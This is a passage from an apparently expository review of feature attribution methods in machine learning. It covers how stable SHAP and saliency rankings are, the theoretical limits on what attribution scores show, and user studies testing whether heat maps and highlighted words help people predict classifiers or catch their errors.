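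### Intervals, ties, averages and training for agreement

An interval around each score is the most direct remedy, but it has to cover the right kind of variation. Intervals from reruns on one model show the sampling error for that model, but not how the scores would change after retraining. *The Attribution Impossibility* compared several ways to stabilize a ranking, using artificial data with groups of correlated features. The table shows how often the order of two features from the same group flipped.

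| Procedure | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.7 | Correlation 0.9 | Pairs ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP on one model | 16.0% | 16.4% | 18.7% | All |
| Repeated resampling with one model | 16.2% | 16.1% | 18.8% | All |
| Average over 25 models | 3.8% | 3.1% | 3.7% | All |
| Ranking only if intervals don't overlap | 0.2% | 0.8% | 3.1% | About 55% |

Resampling with one model made no difference, because the instability came from the models. Leaving close pairs tied reduced the flips most, but it left almost half the pairs without an order. That is acceptable if the missing order would have been unreliable. Analysts can still report the total score for a group of tied features, which may be stable even when the split within the group is not.

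The preprint recommends averaging absolute SHAP values over at least 25 models and claims that this brings the flip rate below 1%, but its table shows rates of 3% to 4%. For the two measures of tumour size, the rate was still 30% with 25 models. It was zero with 50, but the experiment had only 50 models, so every average of 50 was identical and no flips were possible. The preprint's formula suggests that this pair needs about 120 models.

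Averaging also changes what the scores describe. Suppose salary scores 0.3 and bonus 0.1 in the model a lender uses, and the two scores are swapped in a retrained model. Both features average 0.2. This is a fair summary of the two models, but it is wrong for an applicant the lender refused using the first model. To explain that refusal, the lender needs the first model's scores, with a note that retraining could change their order.

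The lender could avoid the conflict by basing its decisions on the average prediction of all 25 models. Shapley values are weighted sums of a model's outputs, so the average of the models' signed SHAP values equals the SHAP value of their average prediction, if all are computed with the same value function and baseline. The averaged scores would then describe the system in use. The equality doesn't hold for averages of absolute values, and running 25 models takes more computation than running one.

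Developers can also select or train models for stable explanations. Sengupta and colleagues propose favoring checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) whose explanations change little. In their test on simulated electricity data, the model chosen this way had the same accuracy and stability as the one chosen by the usual rule of lowest error.

A more direct approach is to penalize a model during training whenever two explanation methods disagree about it. This changes the model as well as its explanations. A model can reduce the penalty by becoming closer to linear, since Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input give the same scores for a linear model with a baseline of zero. If accuracy doesn't drop, the result may be a simpler model that is easier to explain. But agreement between the methods is then weaker evidence of faithfulness, because the training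 rewarded it. The developer would have to test the explanations in a way that the training did not reward, for example with a planted shortcut.

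## Deciding what the scores allow one to conclude

People can draw false conclusions from scores that are exact, faithful to the model and stable across reruns. An attribution that satisfies completeness divides the difference between one prediction and a baseline output among the features. Readers often want to know something else, such as what would happen if a feature changed, whether the feature is related to the outcome, or which features determined the decision.

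### Would raising the feature raise the output?

*Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals* uses SHAP values and describes a positive one as meaning that the feature "generally increases the output of the model". This doesn't imply that a higher value of the feature gives a higher output, although it is easy to read it that way.

Even for a linear model, the sign of a feature's score may not show whether increasing the feature would raise or lower the prediction. In the earlier insurance example, each past claim adds $20 to the premium, and the average driver has made half a claim. For a driver with no claims, the score for claims is 20 × (0 − 0.5) = −$10, yet a claim would raise the premium by $20. The score is negative because this driver has fewer claims than average. With a linear model, the analyst can work out the direction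 by also checking whether the driver's value is above or below the baseline mean.

This check can also fail for a curved model, such as f(x) = x². If the baseline is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average output is 1/3. Since there is only one feature, completeness fixes its score at x² − 1/3.

| x | Output | Score | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.32 | 0.2 |
| 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 1.16 |
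| −0.9 | 0.81 | 0.48 | −1.8 |

The score is negative at x = 0.1 even though the output rises with x there, and positive at x = −0.9 even though the output falls as x rises. Because 0.1 is above the baseline mean of 0, the check that works for linear models would wrongly indicate that the output falls as x rises.

As the middle row shows, a feature can score zero even when the output is sensitive to it. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied the entry rules of cancer trials and took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule "had no effect" on the comparison of patient survival. A near-zero score can't support that conclusion by itself. Similarly, each symptom in the sickness score gets +1, although removing either one raises the output.

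### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this problem affects every method that has both completeness and linearity. Linearity means that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function, value and baseline. Integrated Gradients and SHAP with the marginal value function have both properties. The proof doesn't cover conditional SHAP values, although the researchers expect a similar result for them.

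The theorem concerns what the model does when one feature moves within some range around its present value. It rests on two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and part of the baseline lies outside the range in question. If the baseline is the training data, one row outside the range can be enough.
- The possible models include ones that behave in any of the ways the user wants to tell apart within the range, and follow straight lines outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models don't.

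The idea of the proof is to fix the model's behaviour near the input and then bend the model farther away until the score takes any desired value. Suppose the input is 0, the baseline is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the user asks what happens between −0.5 and 0.5. Here are three models that fit together without jumps:

| Behaviour near the input | Output from −1 to −0.5 | Output from −0.5 to 0.5 | Output from 0.5 to 1 | Average output | Score at 0 |
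|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 8x + 3.5 | x | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Falling | 8x + 4.5 | −x | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Flat | 8x + 4 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

All three models output 0 at the input and average −0.5 over the baseline, so every complete method gives each a score of 0.5. Nobody can tell from that score whether the output rises, falls or stays flat. Changing the slope in the left-hand section would change the score without changing the model near the input. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because adding separate functions of the other features leaves this score unchanged.

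Suppose a user has a rule for deciding from the scores whether the model's output rises or falls. The rule's specificity is its probability of answering "rising" when the output rises, and its sensitivity is its probability of answering "falling" when the output falls. Both probabilities are for the worst case, the model of each kind on which the rule is least accurate. A biased coin that answers "falling" 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7, which add up to 1. The theorem shows that no rule based only on the scores can have a higher sum.

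This is what "no better than random guessing" means. It doesn't mean that a user will be right about half of real models. A rule that goes by the sign of the score is wrong for some rising models and some falling ones, so its worst-case sum is 0, but it could still be right for most of the models people actually train.

The theorem limits the conclusions that users can draw from the scores. Sarpong and Commey instead describe it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both of the theorem's requirements.

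The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient, where it exists, can always show whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in the feature. It can be wrong about larger changes, as the saturated examples showed.

### Experiments with trained networks

Trained networks may be easier to interpret than the worst case. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues used five tables (on wine, credit approval, chess, bacterial proteins and the age of abalone) and three sets of small images. They trained ten networks on each dataset and explained each network's predictions on 20 test inputs.

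They established the right answers by direct trial. They moved one feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range, ran the network on 20 altered copies of the input, and kept the other features fixed. They then tested whether the scores could predict the answers to two questions:

- Recourse: is the output higher, on average, when the feature goes up or when it goes down? The rule answered "up" if the score was above a threshold.
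- Spurious features: does the output vary more than it does in 80% of comparison cases? The rule answered "yes" if the size of the score, ignoring its sign, was above a threshold.

The researchers tried 40 thresholds for each rule. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On the tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. On the image data, all five methods performed close to random guessing.

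The image results concern single pixels, and the researchers tested only a sample of ten at a time. They also approximated the SHAP values by blocking out groups of pixels. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about maps that score whole regions.

The recourse rule also put some methods at a disadvantage, because it ignored whether the feature's value was above or below the baseline. In the insurance example, a threshold of zero would give the wrong direction for every driver with fewer claims than average, even though the model is linear. The rule would work for that model if the baseline were the lowest possible number of claims, because no driver could then be below it. In the experiments, Integrated Gradients generally did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum than when it was the mean. Part of the poor recourse result may therefore come from the rule rather than from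 a lack of information in the scores. This doesn't weaken the theorem, which also covers rules designed for a particular input and baseline.

### Does the worst case matter in practice?

One possible objection is that the theorem covers models that training would rarely produce, such as those in the table above with a steep section just outside the range of interest. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that their theory doesn't rule out that the structure of real data or the way networks learn could make the scores more informative.

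Excluding steep models doesn't solve the problem, because ordinary models with no steep section can also share a score. With the same baseline and an input of 0, the models x, −x and 0 all score 0.

Bilodeau and colleagues also give an average-case result for models of the form axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. When the input x = 1 is explained with a suitable baseline, the score and the slope have opposite signs in between a quarter and a half of the models. The proof requires the baseline to have a mean of zero, but the formal statement omits this condition. Without it, the share can be far lower, such as about 2% when n is 2 and the baseline is the single value 0.775.

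For some kinds of model, scores may be a useful hint about whether changing a feature would raise or lower the output. To find out whether they are, the analyst has to change features and rerun the model, which shows the direction of the effect without the scores.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this direct approach, which takes little computation for one feature. They needed 20 runs per feature to establish the right answers in their experiments. Their SHAP values for the tables used 500 sampled coalitions and 100 background rows, or about 50,000 runs per explanation.

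The number of runs grows exponentially if several features can change together. For ten features, the researchers calculate that about 20,000 runs give a more than 90% chance of detecting a model whose output changes by more than 1% when the features change by 5%. This guarantee requires a known limit on how fast the output can change. Like marginal SHAP values, direct trials can depend on off-distribution inputs, such as an applicant whose income doubles while the tax paid stays the same.

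### Is the feature related to the outcome?

Suppose one sensor picks up a signal of 1 plus background noise of 2, so it reads 3. Another sensor picks up only the noise and reads 2. A model that predicts the signal can subtract the second reading from the first and get exactly 1. With a baseline of zero for both readings, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input all give scores of 3 and −2. The second reading gets a large score even though it is unrelated to the signal.

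*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) discusses such features, which statisticians call suppressor variables. A suppressor improves predictions by helping the model remove irrelevant variation from another feature. In one example, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model may use age to judge whether a patient's reading is unusually high. Age then gets a score, although the disease is no more common among older people.

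The noise doesn't have to cancel perfectly. If the noise in two features has the same spread and a correlation of 0.8, the best linear model subtracts 0.8 times the second feature from the first.

The conditional value function reduces the problem in the sensor example but doesn't remove it. Suppose the signal and the noise are independent and normally distributed, with zero means and equal variances. Given only the first reading of 3, the expected signal is 1.5. The second reading alone gives no information about the signal, yet its conditional score is −0.25, while the first reading's is 1.25. Haufe and colleagues list SHAP with either value function, LIME, Integrated Gradients, the gradient and layer-wise relevance propagation among the methods that give scores to suppressors.

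The score of −2 still describes the model correctly. If someone types in 3 instead of 2 for the second reading and leaves the first alone, the output falls from 1 to 0. But if the noise itself rises from 2 to 3, the readings become 4 and 3, and the output stays at 1. The effect of a change therefore depends on whether someone edits a value entered into the model or the thing being measured changes.

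The noise reading would also score as important in a removal test, because the model does worse without it. Haufe and colleagues regard this as a limitation of such tests. It is one if someone uses the test to find features related to the outcome, but the result correctly shows that the model needs the noise reading.

Suppressors affect several common uses of scores:

- Auditing for bias. A hiring model may use age to correct a test on which older applicants do worse for reasons unrelated to the job. Age gets a nonzero score although the model uses it to remove an effect of age. Whether an employer may use age in this way is a separate legal and ethical question.
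- Scientific discovery. A gene with a high score may only help the model to correct another measurement, so the score is not evidence that the gene is linked to the disease.
- Choosing a treatment. Changing a suppressor in the input can change the predicted risk, but changing it in the patient would have no effect on the disease. The same is true of a symptom that the disease causes. Treating the symptom may lower the predicted risk and leave the disease as it was.

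Simple models have the same problem. The weights in the sensor model are 1 and −1, but the −1 is not a sign that noise is related to the outcome.

Haufe and colleagues favour methods that give a nonzero score only to features statistically associated with the outcome. The Pattern method, for example, measures how each feature varies with the output of a fitted linear model. In the sensor example, the output is the signal, which doesn't vary with the noise, so the noise reading scores zero. Later versions extend the idea to nonlinear models.

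This requirement also has drawbacks. It allows a score for a feature that the model ignores, such as the postcode in the earlier lending example, and it excludes features that are informative only together. Suppose an alarm sounds when exactly one of two switches is on, and each switch is on half the time, independently of the other. Neither switch alone is associated with the alarm, so neither could get a score, although together they determine whether it sounds.

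### Which features guarantee the prediction?

A refused applicant may ask which facts were enough to settle the decision. In logical terms, a set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their present values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if dropping any one of its features breaks the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

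Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, argue that SHAP values are misleading because irrelevant features can get larger scores than relevant ones. A small model from Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, shows how this happens. It has two features, A and B, each of which is 0 or 1:

| | B = 0 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|
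| A = 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| A = 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input being explained has A = 1 and B = 1, and the output is 1. Fixing A at 1 guarantees this output, so A alone is the only minimal sufficient set. B is irrelevant because changing it has no effect while A is 1.

If all four combinations are equally likely, the average output is 0.75 with neither feature known, 1 with only A known, 1.25 with only B known and 1 with both known. The SHAP values are therefore 0 for A and 0.25 for B.

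| Feature | Change when added first | Change when added second | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

The relevant feature, A, scores 0 because its two effects cancel. All the credit goes to B, which is irrelevant, because B makes a difference when A is 0 and the average includes those cases. The marginal and conditional value functions give the same scores here because the features are independent.

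Such examples also exist among continuous models and larger ones. Létoffé and colleagues describe a continuous model in which the relevant feature scores 0 and the irrelevant one scores 0.5. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that yes-or-no functions with any number of variables can have the same kind of reversal. It leaves open how common such functions are, so the proof doesn't show how often SHAP misranks features in models that people use.

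The most important reply is that SHAP values and sufficient sets measure different things. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) consider this objection in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* and answer that an irrelevant feature should have no importance under any measure. In support, they show that if a set of feature changes alters a prediction and every change in the set is needed, none of the changes is to an irrelevant feature.

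Their result is a good reason not to use SHAP values to decide what to change. But it doesn't show that the scores fail to account for the difference between this prediction and the average, which is what they are meant to do. In the example, learning that B is 1 does raise the expected output from 0.75 to 1.25. Létoffé and colleagues call a score "misleading" when it is zero for a relevant feature or nonzero for an irrelevant one, but this definition assumes that scores should reflect sufficiency, which is the point in dispute.

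Other defenders, quoted by Létoffé and colleagues, acknowledge SHAP's limitations but point to its wide use and its part in published discoveries. The critics reply that popularity can't establish rigour. Wide use is weak evidence on this question, because a study can reach a correct conclusion even if some of its scores were misread.

The critics propose keeping the Shapley formula but changing the value function. A set of features has value 1 if it is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the example, A alone has value 1, B alone has value 0 and the two together have value 1, so A scores 1 and B scores 0. With this value function, a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. The scores also work for classes with no numerical order.

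The repaired scores are never negative and always add up to 1, so they can no longer show how far a feature moved the prediction or in which direction. A coalition that preserves the prediction in 999 cases out of 1,000 has a value of 0, the same as a useless one. For a numerical output, the analyst also has to decide how large a change counts as a different prediction.

Checking sufficiency over every possible input is too slow for complex models. The critics' tool, nuSHAP, can check a sample of inputs instead, but then "sufficient" means only that the sample contains no counterexample. If the sample is the training data and no other applicant has exactly the same income, income alone counts as sufficient, whatever the model does.

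Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP with SHAP on ten tables and a collection of handwritten digits. For a fair comparison, they gave nuSHAP the same inputs that SHAP had sampled. They measured how far the two tools' rankings agreed on the top five features, on a scale from 0 to 1. Average agreement ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 on the tables and was 0 on the digits. Létoffé and colleagues conclude that there is essentially no correlation between the tools, but agreement was 0.84 for a decision tree that classifies irises and about 0.7 for another decision tree. The low agreement elsewhere confirms that the choice of value function matters, but it isn't evidence that either tool calculates its own scores badly.

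### Choosing a direct test

A heat map also doesn't show which property of the highlighted part the network is using. *Signal or noise?*, a 2026 study of networks that classify heart tracings, gives the example of a map that highlights the T-wave, one of the bumps in each heartbeat. The network might be using the wave's height, shape or timing. An analyst could find out which by changing one at a time.

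The table lists common questions and how to test each one directly.

| Question | Do the scores answer it? | Direct test |
|---|---|---|
| How does this prediction's difference from the baseline divide among the features? | Yes, for a complete method with a stated value function and baseline | Check the sum, and repeat the calculation to measure sampling error |
| Would raising this feature raise the output? | No; the gradient answers it only for very small changes | Rerun the model with several values of the feature |
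| Does the model ignore this feature? | Not from a zero score on one input | Vary the feature on many inputs, together with different values of the others |
| What could this person change to reverse the decision? | No | Search for the smallest realistic set of changes that reverses it, and rerun the model to confirm |
| Which features guarantee this prediction? | No | Compute a minimal sufficient set |
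| Does the model rely on a suspected shortcut? | They can suggest it | Add, remove or swap the shortcut and record the output |
| Which property of a highlighted region matters? | No | Change one property at a time |
| Does the model treat two groups differently? | No | Compare decisions and error rates between the groups, and rerun the model with only the group changed |
| Is this feature related to the outcome? | No; it may be a suppressor | Measure the association in new data, alone and in combination with other features |
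| Would changing this feature in the world change the outcome? | No | Run a randomized experiment, or use a causal analysis with stated assumptions |

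## Testing whether the display helps its readers

A saliency map or a coloured text might help people with four different tasks:

- Predicting the model, which means working out what it will answer for a new input. Researchers call this forward simulation.
- Catching errors, or telling whether a particular answer is wrong.
- Deciding with the model, and so reaching more accurate decisions than the person or the model would alone.
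- Finding a bias, such as a classifier's reliance on the snow behind a wolf.

A display that helps with one task may not help with another. Someone who has learned that a classifier relies on snow can predict its output for a husky in a snowy garden, but has to recognize the husky to see that the output is wrong.

### The controls a study needs

Many studies compare people who work alone with people who see a model's answer and an explanation. The second group usually does better, but the answer by itself could account for the improvement. The table gives invented results for doctors who check 100 X-rays for fractures, with a model that is right on 80 of them.

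| What the doctors see | Correct when the model is right (of 80) | Correct when the model is wrong (of 20) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray only | 58 | 12 | 70 |
| Model's answer | 70 | 9 | 79 |
| Answer and confidence | 72 | 10 | 82 |
| Answer, confidence and random map | 74 | 8 | 82 |
| Answer, confidence and saliency map | 76 | 6 | 82 |

Doctors who see the model's answer, its confidence (the probability it gives its answer) and a saliency map get 12 more X-rays right than doctors who see only the X-ray. The answer accounts for 9 of these and the confidence for the other 3, so the map adds nothing.

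The map changes which mistakes the doctors make. When they see only the model's confidence, they accept 10 of its 20 wrong answers. With the map they accept 14, but they also accept more of the right answers, so their total number of mistakes stays the same. Accepting a model's wrong answers is called over-reliance, and researchers can detect it only by reporting results separately for cases where the model is right and cases where it is wrong.

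The random map controls for the effect of showing any coloured picture, which may hold people's attention or make the model look more trustworthy. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive texts. Highlighting words with LIME reliably improved their decisions, but so did highlighting words at random. Without the random highlights, readers of the study might have credited the whole improvement to LIME's scores.

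A study should also report how well the model does alone. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments in which explanations seemed to help. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. They were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the model's help, but the model alone was right 87.0% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting all of the model's answers.

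### Predicting a classifier and finding its bias

The best evidence that saliency maps can help comes from Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They recruited 1,150 people online and tested whether maps helped them learn how an image classifier behaves. In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new photographs. Some participants saw maps while studying, but nobody saw them during the test, when a map made for the predicted class could have given away the answer without teaching anything about the classifier.

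The researchers used three tasks. The first repeated the wolf and husky example, with a classifier that relied on the background. Half of the answers shown were wrong, so knowing the animals didn't help. The second used leaves from two plant families that most people can't tell apart. The third used two species of fox that a standard classifier often confuses. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions in the last round, with about 30 people per cell.

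| Map shown while studying | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Map that ignores the classifier | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Gradient | 73.3 | 82.4 | 58.2 |
| Gradient times input | 67.9 | 79.5 | 62.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.2 | 85.3 | 58.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Occlusion | 78.1 | 82.9 | 55.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |

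Over all three rounds, Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no map for the wolves and huskies, as were the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients for the leaves. The map that ignored the classifier gave no comparable benefit, so these gains came from information about the classifier and not just from having a picture.

No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest this is because a map shows where the evidence is but not which property of it matters, as with the highlighted T-wave in a heart tracing. Consistent with this, maps helped less when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked alike. But the study covers only three pairs of classes, which may also differ in other ways.

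Methods that did well in deletion tests were not more useful to the participants, but the methods also differ in how noisy and detailed their maps look, so faithfulness may still matter. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by varying only the accuracy of the highlighting. They simulated an AI that sorts line charts into two classes, so they knew which stretch of each chart decided the answer. Their 200 participants saw highlights that overlapped this stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice charts with feedback, the participants predicted the AI's answers for 20 more.

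People predicted less accurately with 70% or 55% overlap than with fully correct highlights. Going from 70% to 55% made no further difference, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. So large errors in an explanation harm its readers' understanding, but a small improvement in a faithfulness score may make no difference. All four groups saw highlights, so the study can't show how well people would have done without them.

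Even with fully correct highlights, only some participants predicted well above chance. Some participants whose predictions were accurate described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. People's own ratings were related to their accuracy only when the highlights were fully correct, so a questionnaire is a poor substitute for a test. In *CoAX*, Rawshan and Wang (2026) investigate why such failures happen by modelling the strategies people use to predict a model's decisions from feature scores for tabular data.

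### Catching the errors of an image classifier

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021), Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen asked 320 people to decide whether a classifier had labelled a photograph correctly. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence. Four of the five groups also saw one of the following: a Grad-CAM map, a map from extremal perturbation (which searches for the pixels that best support the label), a map of the most eye-catching object, or three similar training photographs with the same label. The object map served as a control because a separate program made it without using the classifier.

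The table gives the percentage of correct decisions. Two thirds of the labels were wrong, half of them because the researchers had altered the photographs to fool the classifier.

| Shown with the label | Wide range of classes | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Confidence and extremal perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Confidence and object map | 72.1 | 61.7 |
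| Confidence and similar photographs | 76.1 | 57.2 |

For the wide range of classes, similar photographs worked best, the three kinds of map did not differ significantly, and Grad-CAM was only 0.2 points above confidence alone. For dog breeds, extremal perturbation and similar photographs were significantly worse than confidence alone. Most people don't know the breeds well enough to use the extra information, and on altered photographs it tended to make them accept the wrong label.

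The maps look better on unaltered photographs. Nguyen and colleagues weighted these results by how often easy and hard cases occur in the full collection. With the wide range of classes, accepting every label above a fixed confidence was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw the confidence were right 84.8% of the time, and people with heat maps up to 88.8%. But the object map also gave part of this improvement, so some of the gain may have little to do with explaining the classifier. For example, people with the object map rejected more labels, which helps whenever the classifier is wrong.

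The researchers had also tried SHAP, Integrated Gradients and plain gradient maps in a pilot study, but dropped them as too noisy to be useful. In a follow-up with 11 machine-learning researchers, the five participants who saw Grad-CAM were correct 68.0% of the time, and the six who saw similar photographs were correct 76.7% of the time. The follow-up can't show whether Grad-CAM helped experts, because no participants saw the model's confidence alone.

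In one of the 19 experiments in *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), 50 people saw a photograph of a bird and a Grad-CAM map for the classifier's answer, without the name of the species, and judged whether the answer was right. They believed 72.4% of the correct answers and 67.2% of the wrong ones. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations encourage trust even in wrong answers. However, no group judged the answers without a map, and people may believe most of a classifier's answers with or without one. Because the two percentages are close, the results better support the conclusion that the maps did little to help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

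In another experiment, participants saw maps for four possible species and tried to pick the correct one. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Participants were right 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right, so the maps did contain useful information, but only 26.4% of the time when the classifier was wrong. The maps therefore gave almost no help in the cases where a person would need to correct the classifier.

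Participants still valued explanations. For a low-risk use, they would choose a model without explanations only if it was, on average, at least 6.2 percentage points more accurate than a model with them. For a high-risk use, the difference had to be at least 10.9 points. If the explanations don't help them catch errors, this preference could lead them to choose a worse model.

### Highlighted words and joint decisions

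Bansal and colleagues designed their experiments so that people and the model could each improve on the other's judgments. Participants judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive, with help from a model that was right on 84% of them. People working alone were right about as often. Each condition had about 100 participants, who earned a bonus for getting more than 90% right.

On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone and 89% when they saw the model's answer and confidence. Adding LIME highlights for the predicted label gave 88%, not a significant difference. Highlights gave no significant gain on the book reviews either. People working with the model did better than either did alone, but the highlights did not contribute to that improvement.

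The highlights did affect which answers people accepted. On the beer reviews, they raised accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong. But on the book reviews, they raised accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the model's mistakes about books were easy to spot, so people learned to rely on it less. Over-reliance therefore depends on the task as well as the display.

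They also tried highlighting the evidence for both labels whenever the model was unsure. People then agreed with its uncertain answers less often, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. Replacing LIME's highlights with ones chosen by one of the researchers made no significant difference either, so better importance scores alone would probably not have changed the result.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* reanalyzes the same experiments and offers a reason for this. The highlights gave people little information they lacked, because anyone can read a review and see which words are positive. The paper recommends first testing people without explanations to find out where they go wrong, then choosing explanations that supply what they miss.

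Feature scores may help people more when they know the subject. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes a 2022 study by Wang and Yin on predicting reoffending. For tasks where users had some expertise, showing how much each feature contributed improved more aspects of their understanding and trust than other explanations did. The review also reports a trend towards over-reliance on wrong answers with feature-based explanations. In a stock-trading task, though, people relied more on a confident but wrong model when it gave examples than when it gave feature-based explanations.

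### How readers misjudge coloured words

People can also misread the scores themselves. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 people 150 short reviews with words in deeper or lighter red. The participants rated, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each review had been to the model. The researchers had assigned the colours at random, so any pattern in the ratings beyond the effect of colour came from the readers or the display.

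Colour had by far the strongest effect, so people broadly understood the display. But they also rated longer words as more important, up to about eight letters, perhaps because a longer word has a larger coloured area. Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings too, which suggests that people mixed their own judgement with the model's. One participant gave a red full stop only 3 out of 7 because they couldn't see why it would matter. A reader like this could miss evidence that a model is relying on something irrelevant.

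The word-length effect reappeared in a study with German texts and in another with real scores from Integrated Gradients. Showing the scores as bars instead of colours removed this effect. Adjusting the colours to offset the expected misreading reduced another distortion, people's tendency to give higher ratings as the session went on.

The colouring of neighbouring words also affects how important a word seems. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, repeated the rating task with random scores on 150 sentences from Wikipedia. A strongly coloured "New" could make "York" seem more important, because the two words form a phrase. A strongly coloured neighbour outside the phrase made the word seem less important by contrast.

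With SHAP values, neighbouring words again influenced the ratings, but the pattern was different, and within phrases the word to the right mattered instead of the word to the left. A designer therefore can't correct the colours with one simple rule. Scoring "New York" as a single feature would avoid the problem within that phrase, and the same approach keeps "not good" together. Most participants in both studies were online workers without special training, and neither study measured whether the misreadings led to worse decisions.

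### Clinicians with heat maps

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations of medical images. Attribution maps more often improved clinicians' opinions of a system, but their effects on decisions and on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily, were less clear. In several studies, explanations that used similar cases or medical concepts did better on both opinions and objective measures. This resembles the earlier finding that similar photographs can work better than heat maps. The review does not combine the results into one estimate, and it describes the evidence as "methodologically fragile".

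A weak study design can make a display look more helpful than it is. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 scans, first without Grad-CAM maps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they took about 25% less time. Seeing every scan a second time could have made them faster and more accurate even without the maps. The maps may also have helped by revealing that the model suspected a tumour. To separate these effects, the study would need to vary the order of the readings and include some with the model's answer but no map. It also had only three readers, and Ud Din and colleagues treat any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias.

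*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* is stronger evidence for a benefit, because it compared explanations with the model's predictions alone. The average accuracy of 76 dermatologists, giving equal weight to melanomas and harmless spots, rose from 79.9% with predictions alone to 82.7% with explanations. The difference was statistically significant, although 20 dermatologists did worse with the explanations and 34 did better. The result shows that explanations can help experts who are able to judge them more than a prediction alone does, but this system was designed to explain itself as a dermatologist would, and an ordinary heat map might not have the same effect.

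### Users of language models

Recent studies of language models mostly test other kinds of explanation, but they raise the same problem of over-reliance. In *HoT* (2025), highlights linked the steps of a model's answer to supporting facts in the question. With these highlights, people checked answers to arithmetic and reading problems nearly 25% faster and judged correct answers more accurately. Faster checking helps only if people still notice errors, and the paper relates its results to research on misleading citations, which can make people trust wrong answers.

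*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested written explanations and sources with 308 people who answered difficult factual questions. Both made people rely more on the model's correct answers, and explanations had the larger effect. But sources also made people rely less on the model's wrong answers, perhaps because people could check the answers against them.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes a fact-checking experiment in which participants could open two passages of evidence for each claim, and 64% of them opened both every time. Participants also found the model's written explanations useful, especially when the model was right or very certain. Explanations that people find most useful when the model is right may do little to help them catch its errors.

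### Whom to show the scores, and for what

The evidence best supports showing saliency maps to people inspecting a model, such as developers and auditors. They should use maps for many inputs to form a guess about what the model relies on, which they can then test by editing the inputs. They should also be warned that maps may help little when the highlighted parts of two classes look alike.

For people deciding single cases, the model's confidence is a better starting point than a map or highlighted words, if it matches how often the model is right. A developer should add either display only if a trial shows that the intended users do better with it than with confidence alone, and don't accept more wrong answers. Dermatologists and dog owners may get very different results from the same kind of display. If users mainly have trouble checking whether an answer is true, sources or similar cases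 may help them more than scores.

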